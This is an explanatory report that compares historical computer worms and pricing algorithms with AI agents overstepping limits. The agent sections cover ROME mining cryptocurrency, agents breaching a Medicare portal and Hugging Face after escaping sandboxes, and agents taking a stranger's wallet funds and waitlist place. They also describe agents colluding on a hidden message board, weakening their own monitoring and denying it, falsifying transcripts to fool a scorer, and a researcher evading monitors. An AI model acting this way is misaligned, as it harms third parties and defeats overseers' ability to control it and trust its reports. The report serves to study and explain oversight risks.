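Knight's staff owned the servers they were trying to stop. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help, so it soon runs on machines that belong to thousands of strangers. Worms can take over a great deal of computing power, although they have no intelligence and use it only to make more copies. Pricing programs don't spread or conceal what they do, but their owners may still fail to notice or understand it.

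### A student's experiment in 1988

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show that computer network security was inadequate. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention, so he designed it to use very little of each computer's time. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris feared that other programmers would make their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

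Morris had underestimated how often the worm would contact machines that were already infected. If each copy made one such contact a day, it would add one extra copy a week. The number per machine would stay low, because a copy disappeared whenever someone shut down its computer, typically every week or two. But if each copy made 14 such contacts a day, it would add two copies daily. The total would triple every day, and after six days there would be 729 copies for each one at the start. Morris's rule limited the share of contacts that produced a new copy, but not the number of contacts, which grew with the number of copies.

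Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin. *Computer Security* (1989), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, puts the first sightings at 9 p.m. and says that the worm had infected thousands of computers by early morning. It destroyed no files, but its copies took up so much processing time that many machines became unusable. The copies looked like legitimate network traffic, so nobody could detect them until they had reached a computer.

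Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. Newspapers gave a figure of about 6,000. Reportedly, MIT had estimated that 10% of its own machines were infected, and somebody applied that share to the whole internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. Other sites did not necessarily have the same proportion of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated that the worm had reached 1,000 to 3,000 computers. According to GAO, there is no official estimate partly because no organisation was responsible for making one.

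Morris soon realised what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard. They eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting their computers, which also cut them off from news about repairs. GAO found that users did not know whom to tell about the worm, and that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice and had no expert on site to judge it.

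University experts still removed the worm from most sites within two days, although some sites had reportedly not reconnected almost a month later. The worm was easy to notice, which helped. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have gone undetected for weeks while it changed information in people's files. Morris had meant his worm to be just as hard to detect, but it was noticed because he got one number wrong.

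### Slammer's ten minutes

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* from records of internet traffic, including traffic sent to unused addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and say the real number was higher.

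At that pace, growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or two minutes and 18 seconds. Slammer took longer because its copies increasingly tried machines already infected or immune, and because they used so much network capacity that they slowed each other down. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001. It would have taken about ten hours to reach the same number, long enough for an administrator to respond.

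The Slammer worm's traffic overloaded networks, even though its code contained no instructions to cause damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and trouble with data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. A patch for the flaw that the worm exploited had been available since the previous summer.

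Within an hour, people at many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. But the first blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so they relieved the networks without limiting the spread. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, but warned that if Slammer had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm did.

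Slammer was easy to notice only because its copies never stopped sending. Moore and colleagues estimate that if they had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and defenders might never have found many of the infected machines. A fast program can therefore be very hard to detect if it finishes early, because it leaves little activity to observe.

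### How defenders contained Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that the worm exploited. Many owners had not installed the fix, and the worm reached millions of computers. It used little computing power or network capacity, so owners had few signs that anything was wrong, and it disabled popular antivirus programs. Most of the time it waited for instructions. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that experts never established its purpose.

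This dependence on instructions gave defenders a way to interfere with the worm. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Researchers worked out the calculation too, so they could register or block the names first. They also directed some of the names to their own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded the infected machines that tried to connect.

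The defenders had far more work to do than the worm's author, because they had to block every domain name the worm might use and the author needed only one. At first, a company called Support Intelligence registered names at its own expense, which others in the effort considered unsustainable. The companies that run endings such as .com and .org then agreed to block the names themselves, according to Piscitello (2010) in *Conficker Summary and Review*, a report for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. Microsoft, security firms, academics and ICANN joined them in what became the Conficker Working Group.

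The worm's author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across 110 domain endings. The group had less than three weeks to persuade organisations around the world to cooperate, and some national registries refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello concluded that blocking names "does not scale", because each additional name or registry makes a mistake more likely.

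The new version had a weakness, since each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If the machines chose names at random, a single name that the defenders missed would have reached about 1% of them that day, whereas under the old system it could have reached all of them. But infected machines could now also pass updates directly to each other, so the author no longer depended on domain names alone. In April 2009 the author used this version to install software that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus protection.

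The working group considered its biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from controlling most of the infected machines, and its biggest failure to be leaving those machines infected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied the sinkhole records from 2009 to 2014. The attackers had long since abandoned the worm, yet nearly a million machines still carried it after six years. Some countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but when the researchers compared 62 countries, they found no visible effect from these centres. Clean-up even seemed slower than the rate at which people replaced computers running Windows XP, an old version of Windows.

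That result may be a little unfair to the centres. Staff in Germany told Asghari and colleagues that much of the country's response to Conficker came before its centre opened, and some internet providers may have thought a worm that no one controlled was not worth removing. Leaving it in place still had a downside, because some of the same machines also picked up other malicious software.

Blocking a program's instructions makes it harmless only if it does nothing new without them. Computers infected with Conficker kept checking for instructions and, when none arrived, continued as before. An AI agent chooses its own next step, so it could keep acting without further instructions as long as it still had a model to run on.

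### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In 2011 a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

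Eisen watched the two prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. In the passage that Adweek quotes, he explains that once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is an increase of about 27%. Starting at $2,198,177.95, profnath would move to about $2.19 million and bordeebook would then move to about $2.79 million. After ten rounds the price reaches $23.7 million, and $23,698,655.93 was in fact its peak, on 18 April.

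Each rule makes sense on its own. A seller may want to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. Another may charge more because it has better customer ratings, or because it doesn't own the book and plans to buy the rival's copy if an order comes in. The price kept rising because the two sellers' multipliers had a product greater than 1. If bordeebook had used 0.99, the price would have fallen by about 1% a round. Neither seller could have found the fault by checking only its own program.

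The loop ended when someone at profnath noticed and cut the price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program automatically followed, to $134.97, as Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reports. If the sellers had started near that price, the climb to the peak would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks. Nobody concealed anything, and both prices would have been on a public website throughout. An outsider could deduce both rules by checking the prices every day but had no power to change them, while the two sellers, who had that power, were not looking.

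Eisen pointed out that the programs had no "sanity check" on the prices they produced. An upper limit of, say, $500 would have stopped the loop without anyone having to understand it. Such a limit would not help if a program settled on a price that was too high but looked reasonable.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published a simulation of pricing programs that learned from experience. Two programs sold similar products. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what both had charged in the previous period. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate or explained how customers would respond.

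The programs used a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. Each one kept a table with an estimate of how profitable every price would be in the long run after every possible pair of previous prices. There were 225 such pairs, so a table had 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated the entry it had just used:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

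Here s is the pair of previous prices, p is the price the program chose, and s′ is the new pair that resulted. The last term is the program's current estimate of the best long-run profit, with δ as the weight on the future. The number α sets how much each new result changes the old estimate. The program sometimes tried a random price, but less often over time.

In the main version of the simulation, a product cost 1 to make. Sellers who compete in the ordinary way would charge about 1.47, while a cartel would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured the outcome by the share of a cartel's extra profit that the programs obtained:

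Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With two sellers, this share was typically between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To test whether the programs had learned anything like collusion, which high prices alone would not prove, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both returned to roughly their earlier prices. The retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, and fear of such retaliation also holds human cartels together. But an investigator would find no messages or agreement, only two tables of numbers, and an owner might see only good profits.

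Critics doubt that this would happen in a real market. In a 2022 analysis of the algorithm, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel saw no immediate reason for alarm. One obvious difficulty is that the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down in a typical version. That is more than 2,300 years if prices change daily, or about 19 months if they change every minute, with costs and customers staying the same throughout. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that high prices can result from programs that stop experimenting too early, not from any clever strategy. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices ended up much closer to competitive levels when programs also learned from the prices they had not chosen.

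The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, whose study appeared in its final form in 2024, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices more often and react faster to its rivals.

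In the version they circulated in 2020, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one of them adopted it and rose by 28% when both did. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase also began only about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. Because the researchers could not inspect the software, they could show that competition had softened, but not how.

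Language models weaken the objection about time because they start with general knowledge of business and don't have to learn by trial and error what a price war is. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, although neither version mentioned collusion. The agents' written plans expressed concern about starting price wars. This was also a simulation, with a fixed market and no customers who could complain, so it is better evidence of how fast such prices can arise than of how common they are.

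### Who was able to stop them?

The cases differ in whether speed or poor visibility was the main obstacle, and in who had the means to intervene.

| Case | Pace | What people failed to see | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Thousands of computers overnight | Its extent, and at first how it worked | Each site, once experts had found a remedy |
| Slammer | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Very little, as its traffic was conspicuous | Nobody in time; owners could have installed the repair beforehand |
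| Conficker | Millions of computers over months | Its purpose, its author and, for many owners, its presence | Registries could block instructions; only owners could remove it |
| Amazon book | One round a day | Prices that anyone could look up | Either seller, immediately |
| Learning pricing programs | From hundreds of periods to hundreds of thousands | Why prices were high | Each owner, who profits from them |

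Slammer spread too fast for even a quicker human response to help, so only measures taken in advance could have protected the machines. The book's price rose slowly enough that either seller, by checking it once a week, would have caught the loop and ended it before the price reached six times its starting level. A firm worried about its AI agents therefore gains little from an automatic shutdown if the main problem is that nobody checks what they do, and little from a weekly review if the agents can do their damage in ten minutes.

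Conficker and the learning programs also show that owners may have little incentive to intervene, which faster reactions and better records would not change. An infected computer usually still worked, so its owner had little reason to clean it, although it endangered others. The owner of a petrol station whose software keeps prices high has a reason to leave the software alone, and authorities have little basis to act under competition law when no one has made an agreement. The owner of an AI agent that gathers resources while doing profitable work could likewise have little reason to stop it.

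## Have AI agents taken computing power or access that nobody granted?

Owners have a clear reason to intervene when an agent takes their own computing power. This happened to a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba while it was training ROME, an open-source agent for programming tasks. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the episode in a few paragraphs.

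### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted tasks by running commands in sandboxes. The system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, far too many for people to watch.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach parts of the internal network. Others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

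The researchers then compared the times of the alarms with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. The agent had mined cryptocurrency on chips meant for training. In one instance it had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access. The task instructions did not include any of these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks.

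*Let It Flow* calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" fits poorly with "side effects" because an instrumental act is a means to a goal. The paper names no goal that the mining served, and cryptocurrency does not help an agent pass a programming test. If the mining was only a side effect, it is weak evidence that agents seek resources.

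Several explanations fit the published facts. ROME may have treated money or computing power as generally useful, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. It may have been trying commands more or less at random. If one attempt in 100,000 led to mining, a million attempts would include about ten such cases. ROME had learned from about a million public code repositories and from examples of system administration, so it may have reproduced a mining script it had seen. Or it may have accidentally installed outside software that contained a hidden miner, as human programmers sometimes do, and the logs would still show the agent starting the step that led to the mining.

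The irregular timing is slight evidence against a learned strategy, because mining should have become more frequent during training if it had been rewarded. Transcripts of what ROME wrote before it acted would be better evidence. Knowing who received the money would also help. A stranger's account would point to copied or hidden software, while an account ROME had set up would suggest that it was mining for the proceeds. The researchers could also have tested whether reinforcement learning was the cause by giving the same tasks to the model from before that training. They published no transcripts, amounts or test of this kind. Neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to requests for comment when Axios covered the case in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

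The researchers' own training measurements did not alert them that ROME was mining cryptocurrency. A general-purpose firewall detected the mining from its network traffic. If ROME had used the same chips for a calculation that needed no unusual connection, the firewall would probably have missed it.

### Inside four AI companies

METR looked for such behaviour more systematically in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, judging the agents' means, motive and opportunity separately.

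It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Intervention in early 2026 would therefore probably still have worked, provided someone had a reason to investigate.

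METR has so far collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions, and these are part of the evidence about motive. Eighteen come from its own evaluations, where it chose the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's documents account for 21 of the 24 public cases, which probably reflects how much the company publishes as well as how its models behave. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so its list is better evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work than Anthropic's blackmail simulation.

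METR found that agents given hard tasks "routinely" deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

To test whether a misbehaving model could evade monitoring, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately. METR judged that the most advanced models would find it very hard to evade monitoring in the same way, because they needed written reasoning for hard tasks and monitors could read it. That judgement holds only as long as the written reasoning remains informative.

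METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw from the exercise without announcement before approving the release of its private information, and could have that information redacted or made anonymous. METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. To protect its relationships with the companies, it avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The companies could not veto the final text, but all these limits are more likely to have made the report too mild than too alarming.

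The verdict is also dated, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, but its October and November reviews of Anthropic's risk report covered only one of the four companies.

### A fitness class and a Medicare portal

An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agent found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed the person in first place and told him he was now third. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the agent's message, which described the removal as a test of what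 the system would allow.

Andrew learned of the removal only afterwards, when the agent told him. The only known harm was that a stranger lost a place in a queue. But the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, noted the day after the story broke that the agent could not reverse the removal and that Andrew had not explicitly approved it (ASD, 2026).

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* called the incident possibly the first known autonomous cyber attack in Australia. By the time the story appeared in August, an OpenAI agent had already broken into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not yet know about it.

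Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

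OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching through billions of training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

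OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, he said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported possible breaches of three other government systems.

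### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI began publishing such cases under a voluntary scheme on 16 September, releasing six reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A month later the list had 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

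In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent with a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. The agent questioned several times in its chain of thought whether this was ethical, then went ahead. An automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the agent's responses correct, so training may have rewarded the unauthorised access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that something similar led to the Hugging Face incident. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that a scoring program still rewards cheating that it does not detect.

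During a test, another agent found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, which its testers had not given it, and used the wallet to make a payment its task required. It first considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In a second critical case, an agent looking up public data got into internal systems and changed them.

OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It also says it has extended its misalignment monitoring to all traffic from reinforcement learning and evaluations, which implies that some of this traffic was not monitored before.

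Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed earlier.

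In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it found a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude therefore showed poor judgement within loose limits, but did not take access it had been denied. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That does not explain the false tip, because there was no restriction to work around.

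| Case | Agent acted | Company noticed | Company told outsiders | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Agent read non-public files; no sign of personal data |
| Hospital bed data | June | August or September | October | Unauthorised copying of 24 years of data |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October | Unauthorised payment from someone else's funds |
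| False police tip | 18 July | By early October | 7 October | Very little; the tip was in the spam records |

Outsiders learned of these acts between 81 days and roughly four months after they happened. The agents' speed mattered little, because an agent working a hundred times more slowly would still have finished long before anyone noticed.

The published lists are also incomplete. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about the incident for weeks.

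Readers also can't tell from these lists how common such behaviour is, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. An exception is the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. By contrast, Anthropic found four serious incidents in a search of 481 million of its own transcripts. The institute had set the model a hacking challenge, deliberately connected it to the internet and run it without the safeguards that Anthropic's general-release models have. Such conditions evidently make a very large difference, so a low average across all of a company's agents is a poor guide to how one agent will behave when it has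 a hard task and internet access.

### To finish a task, to save for later or to resist correction?

Most of these agents were getting round an obstacle to finish a task. The Medicare agent turned to a second website after the first blocked it. Other agents took hospital data for a task that called for data, a stranger's money for one that called for a payment, and a stranger's place in a queue for one that called for a higher position on the list. METR saw the same pattern in its assessment of four companies' models, so it does not depend on one developer's training. As far as anyone knows, the Medicare agent also left itself no way to get back in, as one would expect if it needed access only for its current task.

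This type of overreach often doesn't require great skill. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through recent tests of unreleased models. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through to outside resources, but it did find models exploiting sandboxes that people had misconfigured.

There is much less evidence that agents gather resources for later use. ROME's mining is the obvious candidate, since money is useful for almost anything, but the reason for it is unknown. Axios reported that before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left credentials where later agents could find them. This is closer to storing resources for later use, although the agents that used the credentials still had tasks to complete.

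Resistance to correction is the hardest of the three to judge, because companies have published few cases and explained them poorly. One of OpenAI's first six reports concerned an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. Two weeks later, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

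An agent that weakens monitoring, for whatever reason, makes its next unwanted act harder to notice. If it does so only because monitoring slows its task, the remedy may be a clearer instruction or a better-designed task. If it is acting to avoid correction, it may look for a way around each new safeguard. The published cases do not show which explanation fits better, but no agent in them is known to have successfully resisted a person who was trying to shut it down.

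## What happened in the Hugging Face incident of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Companies have described most such incidents in a page or two, but OpenAI published a technical report on this one that times the main events to the minute, and three outside researchers studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

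### From a note to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It gave each agent a separate sandbox without internet access and intended the agents to work alone, but they shared an internal service for installing software.

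About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

The behaviour behind the attack first appeared in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software service, but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent lacked a file of protein data and left a note on the service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden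 internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and discovered the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until the agents' heavy use put the service out of action late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. They rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used, which also happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

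Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board was in use, so deleting the messages did not remove anything the model had learned from them.

Later on 8 July, agents set up new message boards. The first message on what became the main board was a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 9 July, agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and on 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users.

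The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July, when an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). That is an average of two or three a minute over the five days from 9 to 13 July.

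OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, it received an alert about unusual activity in its systems. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

### The delay after each warning

People at OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face and two more afterwards. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July.

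| Date | What people saw | Time until the break-in began | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw message board use and forbidden internet access | 46 days | 54 days |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and the message board | 14 days | 22 days |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator rights | 6 days | 14 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | – | 3 days |
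| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | – | 5½ hours |

The first unwanted act on record came before any of these warnings. An agent wrote a file to the software service on 20 April, 90 days before the runs began to stop. The repairs in early July interrupted the activity only briefly.

Low visibility contributed more to the break-in than speed did. The agents went from their first Hugging Face credentials to administrator-level access in about two days, which is fast for a group of attackers. But OpenAI staff first saw the problem in May, 46 days before the break-in, and even a slow response would have come in time if they had understood what they saw.

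Speed mattered more on 19 July, when agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns. One agent also solved its assigned task in the intended way, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

### Why nobody saw the whole

Different people each knew part of what was happening. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the team that saw the message board in May had not made its significance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage. The 27 June responders knew about the board but had traced it to a hacking test. Aggressive behaviour is normal in such a test, which may be why they let the run continue. The July responders treated the problem mainly as a software weakness, which they repaired.

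Hugging Face knew about the break-in but had not traced it to OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Information had failed to reach the people who could act on it, both within one company and between the two.

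Before the incident, OpenAI's software monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the estimate is optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitor with the incident in mind.

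Without such software, people had little chance of following the conversation. The agents posted about ten messages or files a minute for five days. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours to read 70,000 of them.

Some agents also falsified their own records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied (over 7%), the record showed a false result for a command. The researchers noticed only small, obvious tests of this ability. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they planned this openly in their chain of thought. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so human reviewers could have been misled too.

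### What the agents gained

The agents gained most of the kinds of resource that an attacker would want.

| Resource | At Hugging Face and other outside companies | Inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 14 user credentials, then keys to Hugging Face's private network, cloud services, code and staff messaging | 956 stored secrets, some of them for a security monitoring tool |
| Machines | 41 Hugging Face servers, with full control of at least one, and the sandbox at Modal | Administrator control of a research cluster |
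| Accounts | A user's storage account at a company that OpenAI does not name | 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created |

The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and some private test data. One agent suggested to the others that they email a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person.

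The agents also got help from each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the group on the message board grew as agents that were already running found it. More joined as OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July. The agents did not copy themselves. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. An agent can therefore direct far more computing power than its own run provides without starting new machines.

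Later agents reused some of what earlier agents had taken. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the software service. They used these to regain administrator rights.

### What they wanted it for

Nearly all of this effort was aimed at getting a better test score. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore looked for ways to make a stolen answer look legitimate, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about the scorer.

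The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained their flags, so they could have submitted the flags days earlier and received full marks. OpenAI said the agents did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

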